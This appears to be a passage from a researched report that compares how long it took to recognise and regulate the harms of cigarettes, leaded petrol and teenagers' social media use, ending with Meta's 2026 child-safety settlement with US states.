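In January 1954, weeks after the mouse experiment made the news, the polling company Gallup found that 41% of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. That share barely moved during the first years of the industry's campaign, reaching 44% in 1958. It was 78% by 1968, after the Surgeon General's report, and 92% by 1999. The questions varied a little between surveys, but not enough to explain changes of this size.

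People who believed that smoking can cause cancer did not necessarily fear for themselves. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or did not know. These surveys also undermine a defence that, according to the historian Robert Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the companies later used in court. They argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

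Public belief cannot explain when the law changed. More than three-quarters of Americans accepted the link between smoking and cancer by 1968, but the FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009. The Surgeon General's 1964 report probably did most to change public opinion. Later rules came about largely because bystanders had a claim to protection, plaintiffs who had never smoked brought lawsuits, and documents made the tobacco companies look dishonest. By 2009 even Philip Morris, the largest of these companies, supported FDA regulation.

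### Was deceit the cause of the delay?

The industry's campaign began in 1954, so it cannot explain the delay in recognising the danger before then. Much of the delay before 1939 was due to the slow growth of lung cancer, because a product that kills people after 25 years appears safe until then. The slow growth also hid the danger to women, because in 1950 most women who smoked had started too recently to have developed the disease.

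Familiarity best explains the indifference between 1950 and 1953. Kinlen (2005) records in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that 80% of men in Britain smoked. Doll thought the habit was so common that it had "dulled the collective sense" that tobacco might be a major threat. He and Hill had smoked too, and had expected road tar and car exhaust to be to blame.

Addiction explains much of what smokers did after they accepted the evidence, because it made quitting hard and gave them a reason to welcome any doubt. It explains less well why governments were slow to act. In principle it should have hastened regulation, since an addicted customer is not choosing freely. But the companies helped to delay that argument by concealing their own view that nicotine was addictive, and the Surgeon General did not formally declare it so until 1988.

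Britain shows most clearly that deceit alone does not explain the delay in regulating tobacco. Its government accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1954, ten years before the American committee, but made no binding rule until 1965. Ministers had reasons to delay, since tobacco duty supplied more than a tenth of the government's revenue and most male voters smoked. In the United States, tobacco's economic importance had more of its effect through Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states had the power to weaken bills.

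Deceit therefore seems to have lengthened the delay, but it was not the only cause. It most plausibly had an effect in the United States between 1954 and 1964, when belief stalled even as the evidence grew, and later in the courts, where smokers might have won decades earlier if the industry had not hidden its documents. Nobody can say how many years deceit added, because there is no country for comparison where the cigarette industry told its customers what its chemists thought.

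The five dates for lung cancer from smoking, with the United States as the country for the last three, are:

1. Product in use: the 1880s, when machine-made cigarettes reached ordinary buyers.
2. First credible warning: 1939, with Müller's comparison of patients and healthy men. Adler's suggestion of 1912 relied only on two trends that rose together.
3. Public issue: 1953, when the mouse experiment made national news.
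4. Official finding: 1964. An earlier Surgeon General had said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to smoking, but Terry's committee made the first full finding.
5. Binding rule: 1965, the warning-label law. The recognition lag is 26 years, or 15 for anyone who starts the count with the studies of 1950.

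## Leaded petrol: who had to prove harm

Doctors knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol. The Greek physician Dioscorides wrote in the first century that lead "makes the mind give way", and by 1925 doctors in several countries had described children poisoned by lead paint. Companies sold leaded petrol for most of a century, even though the first reasoned warning came before it went on sale. By comparison, cigarettes had been a mass product for half a century before anyone had good evidence against them.

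### A fuel called Ethyl

In 1921 General Motors (GM) was selling fewer cars than Ford, and its Cadillac engine had a problem with knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder. That December Thomas Midgley, a GM chemist, found that tetraethyl lead (TEL) prevented it. Petrol containing TEL went on sale early in 1923. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the additive. The companies kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

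Alcohol also prevented knock. In October 1921 Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the blend there. But alcohol made from farm waste would have cost about $2 a gallon, and the companies expected to earn much less from it than from TEL. By April 1925 Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the press that scientists knew of no material except TEL that would prevent knock.

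In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. He called this a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

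In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's TEL plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions. Reporters then found more than 300 cases of poisoning at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, which the workers called "the house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York banned the sale of leaded petrol.

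The deaths at Bayway had great signal value, but they drew attention to the danger of handling concentrated TEL rather than the danger to the public, who would breathe small amounts of lead from exhaust for years. A company could therefore make its factories safer and appear to have dealt with the problem. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no risk to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and Ethyl had the right to approve the drafts. Scientists at Harvard and elsewhere objected that the bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

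### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Cumming told the meeting no federal law let his service control a product like TEL, even if it proved harmful.

The critics had few measurements and argued from what doctors already knew about lead. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had warned in an April speech that poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be using the fuel by the time anyone in authority noticed (*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost expert on lead, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

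Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, replied that the fuel was safe because 27 months of public use had produced no known poisonings. Lead accumulates in the body, so two years was a short trial. A week earlier, Hayhurst had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public's use of lead, but that he feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Frank Howard of Ethyl made the case for progress openly, calling tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God".

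Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the industry, made the decisive argument. He promised that Ethyl would stop distribution at once if anybody showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, a material so useful for saving fuel should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital director, whom Nriagu names as Touart, argued instead that because leaded petrol was under suspicion, companies should withhold it until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

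Both men asked for facts. They differed over what should happen while the facts were missing, and under Kehoe's rule sales would continue.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts. They had about seven months, and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 they reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. They warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

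Sales resumed that June. The Public Health Service funded no further studies, taking Kehoe's advice that industry should pay for them. Newspapers widely reported that the committee had found leaded petrol safe, although it had concluded only that, after seven months, there were no grounds for a ban. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, saying it was "entirely safe".

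### Kehoe's position

Kehoe later directed a laboratory in Cincinnati that the lead and motor companies paid for, and became Ethyl's medical director. His account of lead, which combined a theory about the human body with a rule about evidence, dominated the field until the 1960s.

Kehoe had measured lead in workers at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and found it even in those who never handled tetraethyl lead (TEL). Critics objected that everyone in the plant breathed the fumes. So he travelled to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any industry, and found lead in the villagers too. He concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Experiments on volunteers persuaded him that people excrete about as much lead as they take in, so a small, steady intake does not keep building up. On this view, poisoning begins only above a threshold. For young children he put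 it at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, because he knew of no case below that level.

Much of this was reasonable. Everyone takes in some lead from soil and food, and the harm a substance does usually depends on the dose. The industry's defenders were also right that nobody can show a substance has no ill effects of any kind, so a rule that demanded such proof would keep almost everything off the market.

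The weakness of Kehoe's studies was that every group he compared had absorbed lead. His Dayton controls worked in a contaminated factory, and his Mexican villagers cooked in pots with a lead glaze, which he knew about but considered unimportant. Comparing these groups could reveal only the effect of the extra lead, and the harm common to all of them looked like normal health. Doll and Hill, by contrast, could detect the effect of smoking because their control group included some non-smokers.

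Kehoe's threshold had a similar flaw. He counted people as poisoned only when they had symptoms a doctor could diagnose. A child who had lost a few points of intelligence would have no such symptoms, and so would count as evidence that the dose was safe.

Kehoe's rule about evidence then made these errors hard to correct. Critics had to prove harm, but for decades the industry provided nearly all the money for lead research, much as the tobacco companies later did through their research programme. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who observed that the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. The company had been right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years, during which the public would carry the risk.

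### Typical and natural

The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring forms of lead in rocks and meteorites. Lead from the air, water and laboratory chemicals kept contaminating his samples. He learned to use filtered air and purified materials, and began to ask where all the lead came from.

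In a 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished between typical and natural lead levels, both of which Kehoe had called "normal". The typical level was what most people had at the time, and the natural level was what people had before mining and industry spread lead around. A typical level isn't necessarily natural, and calling a level typical or natural doesn't establish whether it is safe.

Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from the same year, gives the average American's blood lead as 0.25 parts per million, or 25 micrograms per 100 grams. This was less than a third of Kehoe's danger threshold of 80 micrograms. But Patterson estimated that it might be 100 times the level in humans when their bodies evolved. That would put the natural level at about 0.25 micrograms, and Kehoe's threshold at 320 times that amount. The same measurement could therefore look comfortably safe or severely contaminated, depending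 on whether it was compared with Kehoe's threshold or the natural level. Patterson later illustrated this with three human torsos, using dots to represent lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* describes one dot for primitive man, and so many for the average American and the poisoned patient that the two torsos were almost the same shade.

This is the shifted-baseline problem. When a pollutant has spread everywhere, people measure new harm against a world that the pollutant has already changed.

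Patterson could not measure the blood of prehistoric people, so he inferred the natural level of lead from the proportions of related metals in the body and the environment. His evidence about where the modern lead came from was firmer. Lead atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, and their proportions vary between deposits. The lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had identical proportions, which differed from those of lead that had settled on the sea floor in prehistoric times. Lead levels in Greenland ice had also risen substantially over the preceding decades. Later work supports the scale of his estimate. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, leaded petrol at its peak raised airborne lead to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

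Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, quotes him calling Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology and recommending publication so that readers could see Patterson's faults. But Kehoe also raised the serious question of whether the body could cope with the lead people had added to their surroundings, and he thought it could. Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural and argued that harm increases gradually with the dose instead of starting at a threshold, but he had not measured harm in anyone with an ordinary level of lead.

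Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart in 1966, at Senate hearings on air pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie. When asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of clinical poisoning, Kehoe answered that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive". Patterson criticised the Public Health Service for assessing the hazards of lead in partnership with the companies that sold it. The government no longer relied on Kehoe's assurances, and at the same hearings the Surgeon General, William Stewart, said that low doses might harm children and pregnant women.

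### Catalytic converters and the first rules

Efforts to reduce smog then gave the car industry its own reason to abandon lead. To meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which limited the gases that cause smog, General Motors planned to fit new cars with catalytic converters. These devices use platinum to clean the exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, so it had little to lose by calling for lead-free fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from 1974.

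Converters alone would have ended leaded petrol only as fast as drivers scrapped their old cars. EPA medical staff also feared that engineers might find a substitute for platinum that lead did not damage, and that leaded fuel would then return. They wanted a separate rule to protect health. The agency had proposed one in February 1972, based on evidence that lead interfered with the production of haem, a component of blood, when it exceeded 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official in charge had difficulty finding scientists who would support the proposal in public.

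In December 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol in stages, with a target of half a gram per gallon within five years. Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone, and a court at first set the rule aside. In 1976 an appeals court upheld it, reasoning that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The judges also allowed the EPA to consider petrol together with other sources of lead, so the companies could no longer win by showing that petrol alone would not poison a child. Touart's argument of 1925 had not fully prevailed, since the EPA still had to show a significant risk, but the agency no longer had to wait for proven injuries.

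Demand for converters also helped bring unleaded petrol to Europe. British campaigners wanted lead-free petrol to protect children's health, while Germany wanted converters because air pollution was killing its forests. In 1985, a European Community directive required all members to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989. Nigel Haigh, in an account that Needleman and Gee include, thinks the directive might have failed or come later if either concern had been missing.

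### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, set out to test whether lead harmed children who seemed well. He later wrote much of the history of the dispute, in which he was himself a participant. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, and a seven-year-old might have absorbed most of the lead at two. Bone holds lead for longer, but Needleman could not take bone samples from healthy children, so he used their milk teeth, which also store lead and fall out anyway.

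The Pump Handle describes how his team recruited first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston between 1975 and 1978. Teachers collected the teeth and rated each child's behaviour, so the children didn't need a medical examination. The main analysis compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth to 100 with low levels. The team reported in *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) that the high-lead group did worse on an intelligence test, on tests of speech processing and on a measure of attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Among all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed, teachers reported more problem behaviour as lead levels rose.

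The average difference in IQ was about five points, which industry representatives dismissed as small. It might be small for one child, and no parent would notice it, but if every child lost five points, the number who need special help could double. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of children score below 70 and 2.3% above 130. After a five-point drop, those shares would be 4.8% and 1%.

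Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had also studied lead, argued that Needleman had wrongly excluded about 100 children and had not adequately controlled for other influences on intelligence. Education Week (1992) reported that an industry-linked group had given her about $60,000 a year in research money for about six years. The funding was a reason to check her criticisms carefully, but it did not make them wrong. An EPA panel at first concluded that the study could "neither support nor refute" a link between low doses and impairment, as quoted in a hostile Fox News opinion piece, *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*. After Needleman and the EPA's analysts reanalysed the data, the agency's advisers accepted the link.

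The dispute returned in 1990, when Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, examined Needleman's printouts as defence witnesses in a pollution lawsuit. They then accused him of serious departures from scientific practice. Needleman (1992) recounts in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* that the complaint reached federal officials through a law firm that had represented Ethyl and DuPont. In May 1992, after public hearings, a University of Pittsburgh board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

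A federal review agreed in 1994, but according to Sklaroff (1994) in *Health Column*, it also found that Needleman had misrepresented details of his methods and published wrongly plotted graphs, which he had to correct. The review did not find that the mistakes had influenced his conclusions, according to Valley News. By then more than a dozen other studies had found harm at low doses. A later analysis of seven groups of children linked a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of six IQ points, more than for a rise from 10 to 20. Needleman was one of its many authors, but it did not use the disputed tooth study. Its result is very hard to reconcile with Kehoe's threshold.

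### What the blood survey showed

The other crucial evidence came from a national health survey that tested the blood of 9,832 Americans (Pirkle, Brody and colleagues, 1994). Between February 1976 and February 1980 the average blood lead level fell 37%, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. The CDC, the federal health agency, found the decline in both sexes and in all races and age groups, and ruled out laboratory error and differences in who was tested and when as explanations. Over the same period the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half.

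This was stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because Patterson and others had already traced lead from exhaust into the air and no other source had changed as much. The survey also undermined the idea that the lead in people's bodies was natural and inescapable, since some of it had gone within four years as refiners cut the lead in petrol.

Lead in blood and teeth gave regulators a biomarker, a measurable sign in the body of exposure or its effects. Leaded petrol had no identifiable victims, since nobody could show that exhaust had lowered a particular child's IQ by five points. But a blood test could measure each child's lead level, which a doctor could compare with a limit and officials could track as the fuel changed. Most harms from AI have no comparable measure.

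A biomarker still needs a sensible limit. In 1982 the British government set an action level of 25 micrograms per decilitre after a survey found that most people were already below it, so typical exposure again became the standard. In the United States, the level at which officials considered a child's blood lead too high fell from 60 in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s, as researchers found harm at lower doses.

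There was a move in the 1980s to put more lead back into American petrol, but the EPA tightened its limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon from 1986. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996. The average blood lead of American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

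The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out brings benefits of $2.4 trillion a year and prevents 1.2 million early deaths. Such totals depend on how economists value health and intelligence, and they don't include all the harm done before the phase-out. Much of the lead remains in soil and dust.

The five dates for leaded petrol, with the United States as the country, are:

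1. Product in use: 1923.
2. First credible warning: 1922, when Clark wrote to the Public Health Service.
3. Public issue: 1924, after the deaths at Bayway. The issue then largely disappeared from public debate until the 1960s.
4. Official finding: 1972, when the EPA concluded that lead from exhaust contributed to harmful levels in the blood. The committee of 1926 had found no good grounds for a ban.
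5. Binding rule: 1973, the EPA's order to reduce lead in petrol. New York's ban of 1924 was local and did not last. The recognition lag is 51 years.

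## Social media and teenagers: from internal research to the courts

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and within a few years most American teenagers were using some kind of social media. Scientists still disagree about whether it harms the average teenager. The officials who acted on leaded petrol could measure the lead in a child's blood, but no similar test can show how much of a teenager's depression came from Instagram. Yet in August 2026 a federal court approved detailed rules on how Facebook and Instagram must treat users under 18.

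### Early warnings

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for US children's doctors, published guidance on social media by Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson. They described "Facebook depression", in which teenagers who spend a lot of time on social media sites begin to show the usual symptoms of depression. They suggested that acceptance by friends matters a lot at that age and that the intensity of online life might be too much for some. The studies behind the phrase could not show whether the depression or the heavy use came first.

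Two years later Ethan Kross and colleagues sent text messages to 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks, asking how they felt and how much they had used Facebook. The more they had used it since the last message, the worse they felt at the next. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge brought the argument to a wide readership with a magazine article titled "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?" That December two Facebook researchers wrote on the company's blog that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts report feeling worse afterwards.

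### What Facebook's researchers asked

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving the company. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen testified to the Senate in October.

The figure came from surveys that asked teenagers which problems they had recently had, and whether Instagram had made each one better, worse or neither. Of the girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse, about 22% said better and about 46% said it made no difference. The slide left out the important condition that "one in three" referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American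 users traced them to Instagram.

Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram helped than hurt. It also noted that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. Both points were fair. The surveys had no comparison group of teenagers without Instagram, and they recorded what teenagers believed had caused their feelings. A girl may be right that Instagram made her feel worse, but she cannot know how she would have felt if she had never joined. The same is true of teenagers who said Instagram helped.

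In one disclosed experiment, Instagram hid the counts of "likes" from some users because teenagers had complained that the counts made them anxious. The researchers saw no change in overall well-being.

The documents had great signal value, though they proved little about causation. Six months earlier, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that using social apps to connect with others can have mental-health benefits. Readers now learned that his own staff had been writing slides about harm. Facebook suspended its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. After the newspaper reports, a group of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, opened an investigation (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The investigation led 29 states to sue the company, by then called Meta, in 2023.

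### The dispute over cause and size

Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* appeared in 2024, argue that social media is a major cause of a collapse in teenagers' mental health. In a federal survey of American high school students, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The rise came as smartphones spread, and it was much smaller among boys. A British study of 14-year-olds found that girls who spent five hours or more a day on social media scored 50% higher for depressive symptoms than those who spent one to three hours.

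Two trends rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other, as it was when Adler first suspected cigarettes in 1912. Heavy users may be depressed for other reasons and go online because they are depressed. A Canadian study that followed teenagers over time found that social media use did not predict later depression, but that depression among girls predicted later use.

Luca Braghieri and two colleagues got closer to a causal answer by studying Facebook as it spread from one American college to another between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' answers to health surveys before and after it arrived with answers from colleges that did not have it yet. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. However, the study covered college students, and Facebook then had few of the features teenagers encounter today.

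In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in a huge number of defensible ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring well-being and which other influences they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a large sample of these analyses and examined the range of results. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between teenagers. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues objected that this figure combined girls with boys and social media with television. When they looked only at girls' use of social media, they found a correlation of roughly 0.2 with poor mental health.

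The two results are closer than they sound. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.2 explains 4%. If use and distress both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.06 would put 52% of the heavier-using half of teenagers in the more distressed half of all teenagers, and a correlation of 0.2 would put 56% there. Neither figure shows whether use causes distress, but if it does, even the smaller effect could matter across tens of millions of teenagers, much as a loss of a few IQ points did with lead.

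Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book in the journal *Nature*, wrote that researchers had searched for large effects for years and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She worried that Haidt's story would draw attention away from other causes of distress. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared the spread of Facebook in 72 countries with surveys of well-being and found no sign of widespread psychological harm, although national averages could easily hide harm to one age group.

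The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the research in December 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. They accepted that some features can harm some teenagers, and that other teenagers benefit. Later summaries are similar. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of reviews have found only small associations, but recognises that unsuitable content and constant comparison with others could do harm at a vulnerable age. The debate article *Social media in children and young people* adds that most studies measured how long teenagers spent online but not what they did there.

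### What happens when people log off

The best way to separate cause from correlation is to pay a random group of people to stop using a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and the people who stopped reported that their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Academics ran a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 US election, covering about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. Six weeks away improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The gain was larger, at 0.11, for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram.

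All the participants in that experiment were adults. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the average combined one-day breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks, and that heavy users may feel worse when they first stop, as people do when they give up a habit.

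Meta had also run its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. One employee compared keeping them quiet to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed.

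The flaw is real, but every study of this kind shares it, because participants know that they have given up Facebook and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. A week without Facebook is also a short test. Project Mercury therefore adds one more result in the same direction as the published experiments but does not settle how large the effect is, especially for teenagers. It is stronger evidence about Meta's candour, because the company had a result that pointed to harm and withheld it from the researchers debating that question.

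Haidt's central claim is that social media changed the whole social life of teenagers, so that a girl who quits alone is left out. Even a perfect experiment that removes one person at a time would leave this claim partly untested, because it cannot measure the harm of a platform that everybody else is still using. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for the claim among American university students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to lose it.

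### Getting round Section 230

For most of this period, American courts seldom considered whether social media harmed teenagers. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Olson (2026) explains in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that this provision largely protected Meta from severe penalties through years of scandal. If a girl starved herself after seeing posts that praised starvation, her parents could sue the people who wrote the posts but generally not the platform that showed them to her.

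Judges usually dismissed such cases at the start, which also kept companies' files private. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath during a stage called discovery, which mostly comes after the judge has let the case go ahead.

Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over product design. In 2017 three young men died when their car crashed at very high speed in Wisconsin. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo. Two families argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue. Their complaint was about a feature that Snapchat's maker, Snap, had built, and it did not depend on what anyone had posted. Lawyers for teenagers then made the same argument about endless feeds, notifications and weak age checks. Others have since used it against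 makers of chatbots, which Section 230 may not protect at all, since chatbots generate their own text.

The argument did not work for every feature. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who oversees hundreds of the cases, assessed each alleged defect separately. She let the plaintiffs proceed over poor parental controls, weak age verification and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default limits on time or night-time use, because these concerned how a company publishes other people's content. The surviving claims were enough for discovery to begin.

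Discovery covered everything relevant, including Project Mercury, whereas Haugen had been able to take only the documents she could reach. In August 2026 lawyers for the states questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 slide deck he had co-written on how Meta responds to regulation. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), one slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", and he said he did not remember writing it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that changes Meta's lawyers made to a report on teen safety were a cover-up.

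### The verdicts of 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide one of these cases. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., with Meta responsible for 70%. She said that she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child and had suffered depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts as a result. Lichtenberg calls the verdict the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products (*Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*, 2026). Meta answered that no single app explains a teenager's mental health. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, Law360), and both companies have appealed (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, ABC News, 2026).

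$6 million is trivial for a company of Meta's size, but K.G.M. was the first of nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in the same proceeding. If all of them won as much, which is unlikely, the total would be about $15 billion.

New Mexico had sued separately. In the same month a jury there found that Meta had deliberately broken consumer protection law by concealing what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million and ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers air pollution. (A further penalty of $25 billion against Meta in New Mexico concerns privacy.)

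School districts had also brought about 1,200 cases over the cost of dealing with pupils' distress. Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky, wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme. *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube all settled with the district on undisclosed terms in May, weeks before what would have been the first trial of its kind.

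### The agreement with 47 states

The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety. The states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that reminded teenagers to close the app, and accused him of promoting it publicly although few teenagers used it. Meta had warned in court papers that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, while the states' lawyers had suggested about $200 billion was more realistic.

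On 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. She first held a hearing and pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Her approval made the settlement binding on Meta, which admitted no wrongdoing.

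The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours;
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
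- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised;
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Meta must also check users' ages. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that, within a year, the company has to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the findings.

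Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, of which only about $12 billion is certain. The rest depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and paying comparable sums. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, and it also suits Meta, which would otherwise lose users to competitors without limits. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals.

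Harvard's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) describes the deal as apparently the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco agreements of the 1990s. The $17 billion is spread over ten years and averages less than 3% of Meta's 2025 profit a year. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico had its own judgments, and Florida is still suing. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Keller considers TikTok's promised product changes weak compared with Meta's.

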